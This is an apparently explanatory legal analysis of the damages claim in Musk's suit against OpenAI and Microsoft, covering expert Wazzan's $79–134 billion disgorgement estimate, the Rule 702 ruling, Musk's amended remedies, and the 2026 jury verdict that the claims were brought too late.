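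| | Idanta and the Dunns | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the shares | $2.3 million | $13.75 billion |
| Received, or value of the stake | $3.3 million | $135 billion |
| Net gain | $1 million | $121.3 billion |
| Purchase price as a share of the proceeds or value | 70% | 10% |

Subtracting the purchase price would help Microsoft much less than it helped Idanta, because Microsoft's shares had risen so much. Microsoft had a better argument about its other costs, since wrongdoers can also get credit for money they spent running the business that produced the profit. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft witness testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. GeekWire also cited a report that Microsoft's revenue related to OpenAI had passed $30 billion between 2023 and 2025.

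If a court had added that revenue to the $135 billion stake and subtracted $100 billion in costs, Microsoft's gain would have been $65 billion. Wazzan's percentages would have put its part at $8.5–12.8 billion, below the bottom of his range. This calculation is probably too generous to Microsoft, since part of the $100 billion likely paid for data centers that it still owns and can use for other customers. A fair calculation would have to exclude their remaining value from the costs.

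The facts also differ in ways that favor Microsoft. Dunn had negotiated his ownership of FPI before it existed, and one of the managers had forwarded him an email in which Roberts denied that they had the authority to grant licenses. Nothing in the evidence against Microsoft is as explicit. AML had also been betrayed by its own managers, whereas Musk was a donor to the organization at the center of his case. The precedent supported the remedy Musk sought, but he still had to prove Microsoft's knowledge.

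### The ruling of 25 March 2026

Microsoft challenged Wazzan twice, in the joint motion with OpenAI and in its own motion, which challenged only his calculation of Microsoft's gains. The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied both motions on 25 March.

On secondary liability, Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk. She quoted a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* under which a helper is liable for harm "to which the aiding and abetting made a contribution". Microsoft had cited the same comment to show that a helper's liability has limits. The passage supports both readings, because Microsoft had to have contributed to the harm, but any contribution was enough, without measuring its size.

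On the amount, Gonzalez Rogers relied on *American Master Lease*. Microsoft had stressed that this ruling covers an increase in the helper's assets only "to the extent" that it is attributable to the wrong. She left that question to the jurors, who would decide at trial which of Microsoft's investments, "if any", had caused the harm. Until then, Wazzan could assume that all of them had.

Jurors therefore could not easily have used his estimate if they had blamed Microsoft for only some of its investments. They might have decided, for instance, that it learned of a breach by the October 2020 meeting, after its first $1 billion investment. Removing that investment in proportion to the money invested would reduce the low end from $13.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Removing it in proportion to the profit limits in the first three agreements would reduce the low end to $10.4 billion, because the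 first investment's limit was $20 billion out of a total of $92 billion. Neither method is clearly right, and an expert could have helped jurors choose between them.

Gonzalez Rogers postponed the dispute over double counting until after the trial. "Musk cannot double recover," she wrote, adding that Wazzan's approach "merely provides options for recovery". She did not say that the amounts claimed from OpenAI and Microsoft overlapped, or by how much. If she had later found a complete overlap, the maximum would have been OpenAI's $109.43 billion instead of $134 billion.

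Microsoft did win a smaller point in the same order, which barred Schizer, Musk's nonprofit expert, from testifying about Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers conceded that this subject was outside his report. Wazzan had not studied Microsoft's conduct either, so Musk had to rely on documents and on witnesses to the events, such as Nadella, to connect that conduct with the alleged breach.

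### Microsoft's own expert

Microsoft hired the economist Jonathan Arnold to answer Wazzan. Compass Lexecon (2026), where he is a senior consultant, says he wrote a rebuttal report on Microsoft's alleged gains, testified at a deposition and submitted written testimony for the remedies phase. The firm does not give his conclusions or any alternative figure. Gonzalez Rogers mentioned him in her March order only to bar Musk's lawyers from asking about his past family litigation, which she considered irrelevant to his expertise. The jury's verdict on liability halted the remedies phase, so she never had to choose between his analysis and Wazzan's.

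## Getting the estimate admitted as evidence

In a US federal court, an expert can testify only if the judge finds the opinion relevant and reliable. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that Wazzan's 50 to 75 percent figure failed this test, and they asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude it and every dollar amount he had calculated from it. Musk had no other expert on what the companies owed, so the request threatened his whole claim for money.

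### The test for expert evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a qualified expert must show that each of these is more likely than not true:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

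Christen (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, traced the history of the rule on expert evidence. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court in Oakland. Under the test from *Frye*, a 1923 case, judges excluded any method that was not generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and made trial judges gatekeepers, who must check that expert evidence is relevant and reliable. In 1997 it added that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. In 1999 it extended the gatekeeping duty from scientists to all experts and let judges adapt the test to the field.

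The judge examines how the expert reached the estimate, not whether the estimate is right. Suppose two appraisers value a house by comparing it with recent sales nearby, and one arrives at $400,000 and the other at $500,000. They cannot both be right, but a jury can hear both because each used a sound method that the other side can check. A third appraiser who guesses $450,000 should not be allowed to testify, even if that is the best answer.

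In *Engilis*, the expert used an accepted method but could not support his reasoning. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. The expert, an oncologist, listed the possible causes and eliminated them one at a time. He eliminated obesity because a fact sheet described Engilis as not obese, then admitted under questioning that he could not say whether that was true. He next testified that obesity does not cause this cancer anyway, but his report cited no research on the point. The trial judge excluded his opinion, and Engilis lost the case because he had no other evidence of what caused his illness. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in August 2025.

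Christen also confirmed that there is no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony. Jurors may weigh shaky testimony, but only after the judge has found that it meets the rule's requirements. Some earlier Ninth Circuit rulings had described the rule as having a "liberal thrust" in favor of admission. The trial judge in the Roundup cases once remarked that the circuit seemed "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions" than others, according to Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds*. The rule's drafters amended it in 2023 because many courts were leaving jurors to decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion.

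### The motion to exclude

OpenAI and Microsoft filed their motion in January 2026, after Musk filed his notice of remedies. According to Bloomberg Law, they called Wazzan's approach "admittedly unprecedented". Musk's lawyers filed their opposition by the start of February, and the companies replied on 6 February. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 3 March but took up the motion at a pretrial conference on 13 March.

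Musk's lawyers relied on the "liberal thrust" language and argued that the judge should exclude only "junk science" or "nonsense opinions". They also suggested that she could leave the soundness of the method to the jury, or wait and rule during the trial. In their reply, OpenAI and Microsoft pointed out that Musk had ignored *Engilis*, which they had cited several times.

The companies were right about the standard, but *Engilis* helped them less than they implied. Christen rejected the reading of the older cases as a presumption in favor of admission, but she did not overrule the cases themselves. She also upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert, and appeals courts overturn such decisions only for an abuse of discretion. *Engilis* therefore shows that a judge may exclude an expert who does not explain his reasoning, but another judge might be free to admit a similar expert.

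The companies based their objections on the last three of the rule's requirements.

| Requirement | Main objections to Wazzan's range |
|---|---|
| Sufficient facts or data | The founders never agreed on the 2017 ownership table, and he knew little about Musk's role at xAI |
| Reliable method | He did not justify his four factors or show how he combined them, he assumed causation, and nobody could divide the result |
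| Reliable application | He called a comparison with other contributors necessary but gave a percentage only for Musk |

They also cited Gonzalez Rogers's past rulings in a class action against Apple. In 2022 she had excluded an expert's estimate of the commission that Apple would have charged app developers without its alleged monopoly. She wrote that the expert had "cherry-picked from a few data points" and had no equation or analysis to support the number. In October 2025 she criticized a method in the same litigation because nobody could test or replicate the judgment calls behind it.

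Even a case that Musk's lawyers cited, *Blockchain Innovation v. Franklin Resources*, went against them on this point. The court excluded a valuation expert who gave no basis for the weights he assigned to qualitative factors. Wazzan's analysis was closely comparable because he had not stated any weights.

### Causation and partial verdicts

Two of the objections to Wazzan's method did not depend on the percentage he chose. One was that he ignored causation, because he estimated how much of the nonprofit's value came from Musk rather than how much came from the alleged wrongdoing.

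Wazzan's estimate fits only a situation in which any commercial use of Musk's contributions was wrongful. Suppose a man borrows a friend's van for charity work and uses it in his delivery business. If he had no right to use it for business at all, the van's share of his profit is a fair measure of what he owes. But if the friend had allowed business use on weekdays and the man also made deliveries on Sundays, he owes only the van's share of Sunday's profit, not the whole week's.

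The other objection was that jurors could not divide the estimate if Musk won only in part. This objection was weak for his separate claims, because winning any one of them could have supported the full amount.

It was much stronger for his separate contributions. Suppose jurors had treated every donated dollar equally and decided that only half of Musk's donations came with conditions, and that his recruiting and advice did not count. If Wazzan's 50 percent came entirely from donations, the low estimate against OpenAI would have fallen from $65.5 billion to about $32.8 billion. If donations accounted for only half of the 50 percent, it would have fallen to about $16.4 billion, and jurors had no way to choose between these figures.

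### The hearing of 13 March

At the hearing, Gonzalez Rogers said she did not find Wazzan's work convincing. She expected jurors to see that he had taken his figures "out of the air", according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*, which cited the Financial Times. When Musk's lawyer mentioned the estimate that Musk was responsible for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's success, she interjected "or 2%", The Information reported.

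OpenAI's lawyers argued that no science supported Wazzan's approach and that he was not qualified to offer it. The judge was concerned and pressed Musk's lawyers on what qualified Wazzan to give an opinion on the value of a startup in this industry. She seemed satisfied when she heard about his venture capital investments over ten years, according to Local News Matters. The Information reported that she would let him testify because his calculations essentially used startup math.

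That experience is relevant, but it covers only part of what Wazzan did. Venture capitalists negotiate what share of a company they will take in return for new money, whereas Wazzan was dividing the credit for past gifts, introductions and advice among people who had never agreed on a price.

Gonzalez Rogers also said she would not throw out the testimony based on "a five-page motion". The companies' main brief ran to at least 18 pages, so she may have meant Microsoft's separate request or been speaking loosely.

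She then described what exclusion would mean: "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages, right?" Exclusion would have left Musk without evidence for the billions he claimed. Jury selection was due on 27 April, so he would have had about six weeks to find a new expert, if the judge had let him try. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) confirmed that date three days after the hearing. The trial might still have gone ahead without an expert, because Musk was also asking for an injunction and did not need an economist to show that he had given $38 million.

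A witness's importance is not a factor under Rule 702. Engilis lost his case because the court excluded his only expert on causation, and the Ninth Circuit did not treat the loss as a reason to admit the expert's opinion. The judge's remark may help explain her caution, but it could not justify admitting Wazzan's testimony, and she did not rely on it in her written decision.

### The order of 25 March

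The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the motion twelve days after the hearing. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the issue was whether Wazzan's method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with him. She found that he had adequately explained his range, described in his report why each factor was relevant and how the factors led to the percentages, and drawn on financial literature and his own experience.

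The companies had complained that Wazzan used no accepted method. The judge answered that valuing Silicon Valley startups involves unusual factors and that the facts of Musk's case were relatively novel. She quoted a 2022 Ninth Circuit ruling, *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch*, in which the court observed that experts in uncertain fields regularly "generate novel hypotheses about complex issues". This is reasonable, because a rule that admitted only established methods would bring back the *Frye* test. But a clear explanation is more necessary for a new method than for an old one, since nobody can look the new one up.

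She held that cherry-picking affects how much weight a judge or jury should give the testimony, not whether they may hear it. The companies could therefore ask Wazzan in front of the jury why he had used xAI and left out Tesla. She did not discuss the Apple case, and it is less clear why the same complaint had justified exclusion there. One possible difference is that economists have standard ways to estimate a price in a market without a monopoly, but none to divide the credit for founding a charity.

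She relied on a 2024 decision from the same district, *Lin v. Solta Medical*, which allows a damages expert to assume both liability and causation. That answers the complaint that Wazzan had not proved causation himself, but it does not fully answer the complaint that some of the gain might have been lawful, because fact witnesses can describe what OpenAI did but are unlikely to put a dollar value on each part of it.

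She addressed partial verdicts by drawing on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill litigation, in which the Ninth Circuit wrote that jurors may accept "part, all, or none" of a witness's testimony. She reasoned that if jurors blamed OpenAI for misusing only some of Musk's contributions, Wazzan's testimony might still help them choose an award. That is loosely true, since they would at least know what the nonprofit's stake was worth, but they would still have had to work out the reduction themselves.

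In the same order, she limited the testimony of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist Musk had hired to testify about the dangers of AI. She let him describe the technology's power and risks in general but barred his opinion that those risks could become catastrophic, which relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. Musk's lawyers had confirmed that Russell did not adopt those estimates as his own. Wazzan, by contrast, defended the 50 to 75 percent as his own judgment and gave reasons for it.

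### Whether the remarks and the ruling fit together

A judge can find an expert unconvincing and still let him testify without contradicting herself. Gonzalez Rogers said Wazzan was not persuasive and suggested 2 percent, but both comments were about his conclusion, which Rule 702 leaves to whoever decides the facts.

"Out of the air" is harder to reconcile with the ruling. Taken literally, it describes a number with no method behind it, which the rule excludes. The companies had used nearly the same words in their reply, quoting a 2020 decision about factors "plucked out of thin air". The judge also could not rely on jurors to notice the problem, because under *Engilis* she could not hand her gatekeeping role to them.

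The written order avoids a contradiction because the judge found in it that Wazzan had explained his range, and a reasoned order counts for more than a remark from the bench. But she did not mention his testimony that he had not separated the parts of the estimate, or respond directly to the charge that nobody could replicate it. She cited *Engilis* only for the point that a judge may examine an expert's reasoning, and did not state that Musk had to show the estimate was more likely than not reliable. She may well have applied that standard without stating it. Still, her ruling is more convincing on causation and novelty than on how Wazzan derived a range of 50 to 75 percent from four facts.

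Admitting the estimate was less risky than usual for two reasons. Disgorgement requires only a reasonable approximation, which leaves more room for a rough method. Gonzalez Rogers also expected to set any award herself and to treat the jury's figure as advice. The companies had warned that expert testimony can be "both powerful and quite misleading", but this testimony was unlikely to mislead Gonzalez Rogers because she had already called it weak.

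Gonzalez Rogers only gave Musk permission to present the range. She did not decide that he had created half of the nonprofit's value or that $134 billion was a reasonable award. She also had no reason to test the first two steps of the calculation, because the motion had not challenged them. If she had later accepted the $131 billion stake but credited Musk with the 2 percent she had mentioned, OpenAI would have owed about $2.6 billion, or 69 times what he gave.

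## Who would have been paid, and how the claim ended at trial

Thirteen days after Gonzalez Rogers admitted Wazzan's estimate, Musk gave up any claim to the money for himself. In his amended notice of 7 April 2026, Musk wrote that he would not seek "a remedy directed to benefiting himself personally", either at trial or afterwards. He wanted the defendants to return their gains, including Microsoft's, to the OpenAI nonprofit. If he won, he would ask the judge for five orders:

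- a permanent injunction holding the nonprofit and the for-profit to OpenAI's founding commitments on safety, open research and public benefit
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit
- the transfer to the nonprofit of both men's shares and other personal profits from the business
- the return to the nonprofit of everything else diverted from it, including through deals with Microsoft
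- the unwinding of the for-profit conversion and restructuring

Musk called the last of these the most fundamental. He gave no dollar amount for any of them.

Sending the money to the nonprofit made legal sense because a court that finds a breach of charitable trust normally tries to restore the charity. OpenAI had also already attacked Musk for trying to raid a charity he said he wanted to protect. The change improved his public image too. In its response of 10 April, OpenAI called the notice part of a preplanned press attack, pointing out that the Wall Street Journal had quoted his lawyer Marc Toberoff within minutes of the filing as saying that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself".

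### The nonprofit as both payer and recipient

Wazzan's figures did not fit the new request, which would have sent the money to the nonprofit. He had calculated what the nonprofit gained, on the understanding that it would pay Musk. Paying $65.5 billion to itself would have left the nonprofit no richer, so only Microsoft's part would have brought it new money.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
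| Nonprofit's payment | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft's payment | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total claim | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |
| Nonprofit's net gain if it received the total | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |

On these figures, the nonprofit would have gained only 17 to 19 percent of the amount in the headlines.

Musk's unjust enrichment claim also covered other OpenAI companies, and the result would have been different if the for-profit had paid. A $65.5 billion payment to the nonprofit would have reduced the value of the nonprofit's shares by 26.2 percent of that sum, leaving it with a net gain of $48.3 billion at the expense of employees and investors. At the high end, the net gain would have been $80.8 billion. But Wazzan had testified that the nonprofit was the only OpenAI defendant whose profits he had analyzed, so Musk had no expert evidence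 that the for-profit owed either the $65.5 billion or the high-end amount.

The attribution share also lost its purpose. Wazzan credited 50 to 75 percent of the value to Musk because he expected Musk to be paid. If Microsoft had profited wrongly from a charity's assets and had to repay the charity, it would not matter which donor had provided them. Without the attribution share, the claim against Microsoft would have been $26.6–33.4 billion. Removing the 26.2 percent factor too would have raised it to the whole gain implied by Wazzan's figures, about $101.5–127.5 billion. The amended notice could therefore have supported a much larger claim against Microsoft, but Wazzan had not calculated one.

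Musk had no estimate of Altman's and Brockman's personal profits, though they would have been easier to value. Recovering them was the most conventional disgorgement claim available to him, because a trustee who makes money from his position normally owes it to the trust. An expert could have started with the price of each man's shares. Brockman had written in his private journal about making $1 billion, and Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* says he has since made about 30 times that.

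Unwinding the restructuring would have made the calculation even harder by canceling the shares whose value Wazzan had used, possibly leaving little to disgorge. Musk did not explain how the two remedies would work together, or what would happen to the investors who had agreed to put $122 billion into OpenAI in a funding round that closed about a week before he filed the notice.

### OpenAI's objections

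OpenAI argued that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not replace it less than three weeks before trial. Lawyers on both sides had spent months preparing for a claim by Musk against the nonprofit. A claim for the nonprofit's benefit would need different witnesses and evidence, and the judge would have to reconsider many of her pretrial rulings.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, and Musk had asked the judge to keep documents about their review out of the trial. In March his lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told her that what the attorneys general had done had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Less than four weeks later, Musk asked her to undo the transaction they had approved, and the evidence he had tried to exclude became central to OpenAI's defense.

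Musk argued that he was only filling in details, because his January notice had reserved the right to seek an injunction. OpenAI did know he might seek one, but he had not reserved a right to have the money paid to someone else. In January he had said he was personally entitled to it. When Gonzalez Rogers remarked in March that he was not seeking any other kind of remedy, his lawyer did not correct her.

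Musk wanted the court to keep authority over any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected the founding commitments. OpenAI also objected that this would leave a federal judge managing its business indefinitely and displace the two attorneys general who already supervised the nonprofit. It opposed unwinding the recapitalization, arguing that Musk had learned the terms in September 2025 but had neither tried to block the deal nor amended his complaint after it closed.

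### Standing to sue for the nonprofit

In a derivative claim, a person sues on behalf of an organization, and any recovery goes to the organization. Musk's original 26 claims included three of these. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them because Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring them, and confirmed this in an order of 1 May 2025. OpenAI argued that Musk's request for money to go to the nonprofit was effectively a derivative claim.

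Musk relied on section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which allows certain parties to sue over a breach of charitable trust and obtain damages or other remedies. Those who can sue include the charity, its officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the trust's assets. Musk had left the board in 2018, and California's attorney general had declined to join his suit, so he needed to show such an interest. He cited a 2005 case in which a donor had sued a foundation at UCLA to enforce the terms of an endowment.

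OpenAI's argument that paying the charity would make Musk's claim derivative probably went too far. Any successful suit to enforce a charitable trust benefits the charity, and Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that Musk's trust claim could go to trial. If paying the charity made every such claim derivative, a donor with standing could never obtain the most natural remedy. But Musk had weakened his position by arguing earlier that he deserved the money because he had suffered a "distinct harm."

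OpenAI had the better argument on whether Musk could seek Altman's removal from the nonprofit's board. Under section 5223 of the same code, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director, and Musk was none of these. He had cited two cases in which courts removed directors, but the attorney general had brought both. The section concerns directors, so it is less clearly an obstacle to removing Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit.

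### How the judge responded

Gonzalez Rogers let the case continue, although OpenAI had suggested she end it, but she did not approve the new remedies. She split the trial into liability and remedies phases, which let her put off most of the dispute. On 13 May, the last day of testimony in the liability phase, she still had not ruled on how far Musk could pursue the nonmonetary orders, according to Local News Matters.

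KTVU's *Live updates* reports that about two weeks before closing arguments, Musk's lawyers told the judge he did not personally want the damages and planned to donate them to the nonprofit. She answered that the whole case rested on his claim for damages, and that he could either drop the case or proceed on the understanding that he would receive them.

Under the amended notice, by contrast, the defendants would have returned their gains directly to the nonprofit. If Musk received the money first, he would avoid much of the argument over derivative claims, and Wazzan's assumption about who would be paid would still hold. But the nonprofit would have to pay him tens of billions of dollars and rely on him to give it back. Other reports, including OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), still described the money as going to the nonprofit. The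 reports agree that the nonprofit would end up with the money but differ on whether Musk would receive it first, and the verdict came before the judge had to decide.

### What jurors heard about money

With the fraud claims gone, the nine jurors considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and of aiding and abetting against Microsoft. The judge alone would decide any remedy.

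Both sides still talked often about money to show how the for-profit had affected the nonprofit. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, said the nonprofit had benefited from forming the for-profit. "So you took $60 million, and you grew it into $200 billion," he told the jury, according to KTVU. Molo suggested to Altman that the nonprofit would have had far more money if OpenAI had raised donations instead of making commercial deals with Microsoft. He pointed out that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year. At that rate, raising $200 billion would take about 67 years. Altman said he did not believe he could have got much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit by any means.

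Under the January notice, a richer nonprofit meant a larger payment to Musk, because Wazzan's calculation began with the nonprofit's wealth. Once Musk amended the notice to present the nonprofit as the victim, its $200 billion helped OpenAI argue that nobody had robbed it. The nonprofit could still have lost out if, for example, it had been entitled to $300 billion. Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the for-profit and Microsoft, but Coates replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis.

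OpenAI also called Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, who traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. If he is right, OpenAI did not misuse the cash itself, so Musk had to argue that it misused what the cash had helped to build. Trust law allows this argument because a claim to property can extend to what that property becomes, but such misuse is harder to prove than a payment for an improper purpose.

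On 14 May, in his closing argument, Molo told jurors that "we are not asking for money". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt objected, and during the next break Gonzalez Rogers told Molo to retract the statement or drop the claim for billions of dollars. He apologized, and she told the jurors that Musk was seeking damages but that their verdict form would have no question about them.

The sentence was misleading even on Musk's own account, because he was asking the defendants to give up billions of dollars, whoever received them. It could also have made him look like a donor with nothing to gain, which was useful because OpenAI said his real motive was to help xAI.

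### The $150 billion figure

By the trial, some news reports were giving the claim as $150 billion instead of $134 billion, including those from KTVU and OPB and Fortune's (2026) report on the verdict. The amended notice contains no amount, so the larger figure did not come from there. Wazzan's estimate apparently had not changed, since Compass Lexecon, the firm whose experts opposed him, still gave a range of $79 billion to $135 billion after the trial.

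A higher valuation does not explain the difference. If Wazzan had used OpenAI's value of $730 billion before the new money in its 2026 funding round, and Microsoft's part had grown in proportion, the range would have been about $115–196 billion. Adding Brockman's stake of about $30 billion to the original maximum would give roughly $164 billion. The most likely explanation is that someone rounded $134 billion up generously and others repeated the rounded figure.

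### The remedies phase

Gonzalez Rogers opened the remedies phase on Monday, 18 May, the same day the jury began deliberating. She heard it without the jurors present, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). Local News Matters had written that a verdict for the defendants would probably stop the remedies phase midway. The jury started at 8:30 a.m. and took less than two hours, so the judge had little time to hear evidence.

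Wazzan appears to have testified that morning. AIChief's *Musk Taps C. Paul Wazzan for Damage Assessment*, a brief summary of a post by The Verge, describes the judge questioning him. He could not confirm how many investments Musk had made (the data company PitchBook counts 11) or how many had succeeded. He also could not give the usual failure rate for Silicon Valley startups or the average success rate of venture capital firms. The summary covers only a few of the judge's questions, so it is weak evidence of how he performed overall.

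Those questions went to the basis of Wazzan's estimate. He had justified the early cutoff for donations by saying that early money mattered more. Investors pay less for early shares largely because most startups fail. If a new venture has a one in ten chance of surviving to its next stage, an investor who puts in a dollar at the start needs to own ten times as much as someone who invests a dollar after it has survived, to get the same expected return. Musk's share of all donations from 2016 to 2020 reaches 50 percent only if an early dollar is worth about five and a half later ones, which on this simple reasoning implies a survival rate of about 18 percent. If Wazzan had known the failure rate, he could have used it to defend his low estimate.

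Musk's record as an investor mattered because Wazzan had used Musk's large stake in xAI as evidence of what he usually owns in companies he helps to found. A large stake in a successful company is weak evidence of the value of a founder's help unless one also looks at the companies that failed.

Two experts responded for the defendants. Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, addressed Wazzan's analysis of OpenAI's gains, and Jonathan Arnold addressed the part on Microsoft. Compass Lexecon says both submitted written direct testimony, which takes the place of a witness's opening answers in court. The firm does not report their conclusions, so it is unclear whether they offered lower figures or only argued that Wazzan's were unreliable. The judge stopped the phase after the verdict.

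### The deadlines for suing

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim. In California, the period often starts when the claimant learns of the wrong or has good reason to suspect it, though reassurances from someone the claimant is entitled to trust can delay the start. KTVU reported that the limits in Musk's case were two to three years. California usually allows two years for unjust enrichment, so the three-year limit presumably applied to breach of charitable trust. Aiding and abetting normally has the same limit as the wrong the defendant assisted.

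| Claim | Likely limit | Date of suit | Too late if Musk knew enough before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 2024 | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 2024 | August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | November 2024 | November 2021 |

If the court had counted from the state suit that Musk filed in February 2024 and later withdrew, the first two dates would have moved back by only about five months.

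OpenAI had plenty of evidence from before those dates. Musk had discussed a for-profit with the other founders in 2017, and he testified that he began to lose trust in the team around then, according to Bloomberg. In 2019 Altman sent him the draft announcement of the new for-profit. On 24 September 2020, after Microsoft got an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

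Microsoft's lawyer questioned Musk about that post at trial. Musk said he had meant it at the time, but that Altman later reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and could release its technology to the public, according to The Mendocino Voice. This was a reasonable answer in principle, because a donor who raises a concern and receives a false reassurance should not necessarily lose his claim for believing it. But the jurors had to accept that the reassurance ended Musk's suspicions for at least another ten months, even though he knew the business well and the for-profit and Microsoft's investment in it were public.

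In his closing argument, Molo also said that Musk had not opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit, and that the wrong occurred when the for-profit overtook the charity's mission and its leaders enriched themselves. On that view, what Musk knew in 2019 or 2020 did not start the limitations period, because the most serious misconduct had not yet happened. Altman dated OpenAI's decision to remove its open-source commitment from its corporate charter to 2022, which was also after the likely cutoff for the trust claim.

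OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy tried to block that argument by telling jurors that any charitable trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing. If they agreed, any earlier breach was too old to sue over, and no later breach was possible. Her argument has a weakness, because a charity still has duties over a gift after the donor stops giving. It is stronger if OpenAI had already spent all of Musk's money properly, as Dudney testified.

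Musk's position on timing also conflicted with his claim for money. Wazzan had treated every gain since the for-profit's creation in 2019 as wrongful. If the for-profit was acceptable at first and the wrong came only after August 2021, some of the gain was lawful, and Wazzan had not worked out how much. Musk could avoid this problem by saying that the wrong began in 2019 and that Altman had hidden it from him, but he would then have to explain why he hadn't known about it despite the public announcement, the draft Altman sent him and his own 2020 post.

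### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI and its leaders too late. The claim against Microsoft depended on the trust claim, so it failed too. Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict, according to The Decoder (2026).

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether the defendants had been unjustly enriched. Murray and Andhov (2026) also stressed in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury had not ruled on the core claims. The judge made no finding on how much the defendants had gained, what share of it was due to Musk, or who should receive the money. Wazzan's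 range was still only an expert's estimate when the case against OpenAI and Microsoft ended.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and accused the judge of using the jury as a "fig leaf". Savitt replied that the decision was substantive, because Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor, according to askhoma's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Savitt is right that deadlines serve a real purpose. Musk had waited while OpenAI raised billions of dollars and its value rose enormously, which also made his claim much larger than it would have been in 2020. But the jurors had to find only that he had waited too long, whatever his reason.

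OpenAI might have won on the other questions too. Savitt told The American Lawyer that only Musk had testified to false promises by Altman and Brockman in 2017 and 2018, and that Musk's own witnesses had contradicted him. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, testified by video that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations. This evidence would have mattered if the jurors had reached the trust claim, but their verdict does not show what they thought of it.

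### The appeal and what it could reopen

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The court decided only that he sued too late, so it did not approve the conduct he complained about. At most, the ruling could make it harder for donors to bring old claims.

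Musk could not necessarily appeal at once. Federal appeals courts usually wait until the trial court has decided every claim, and many of his other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still on hold. Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers to let the appeal go ahead without waiting for them. A judge can allow this by entering a final judgment on some of the claims if she finds no good reason for delay. Musk would then normally have 30 days to file a notice of appeal, or longer if he first asked her for a new trial.

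As of early December 2026, the 18 May dismissal is the last publicly reported ruling on the $79–134 billion claim. No Ninth Circuit decision or order by Gonzalez Rogers reopening the case has been reported. It is unclear from public reports whether she has entered a separate judgment or whether Musk has formally filed his appeal.

Overturning the decision on its facts would be difficult. Because the jury was advisory, the finding that Musk sued too late is legally the judge's, and an appeals court would normally reject it only if it was clearly wrong. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, such as an incorrect instruction about when the time limit for suing began to run. He could also argue that he was entitled to a binding jury, but he had agreed to an advisory one in April.

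If Musk won a reversal, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or been unjustly enriched before awarding any money, since the jury left both questions open. If the Ninth Circuit revived only the unjust enrichment claim, Microsoft would remain out of the case and the original range would fall to $65.50–109.43 billion. Reviving the trust claim could bring Microsoft back, though a court would still have to find that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach the trust.

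If Musk won on liability, the judge would have to restart the remedies phase and settle the disputes she had postponed, including whether Musk could recover money for the nonprofit and whether the amounts claimed from OpenAI and Microsoft overlapped. She would also need a new valuation date, because by November 2026 OpenAI's reported value was two and a half times the figure Wazzan used. Unwinding the restructuring would be harder than at the time of the trial, because more investors have bought shares since then.
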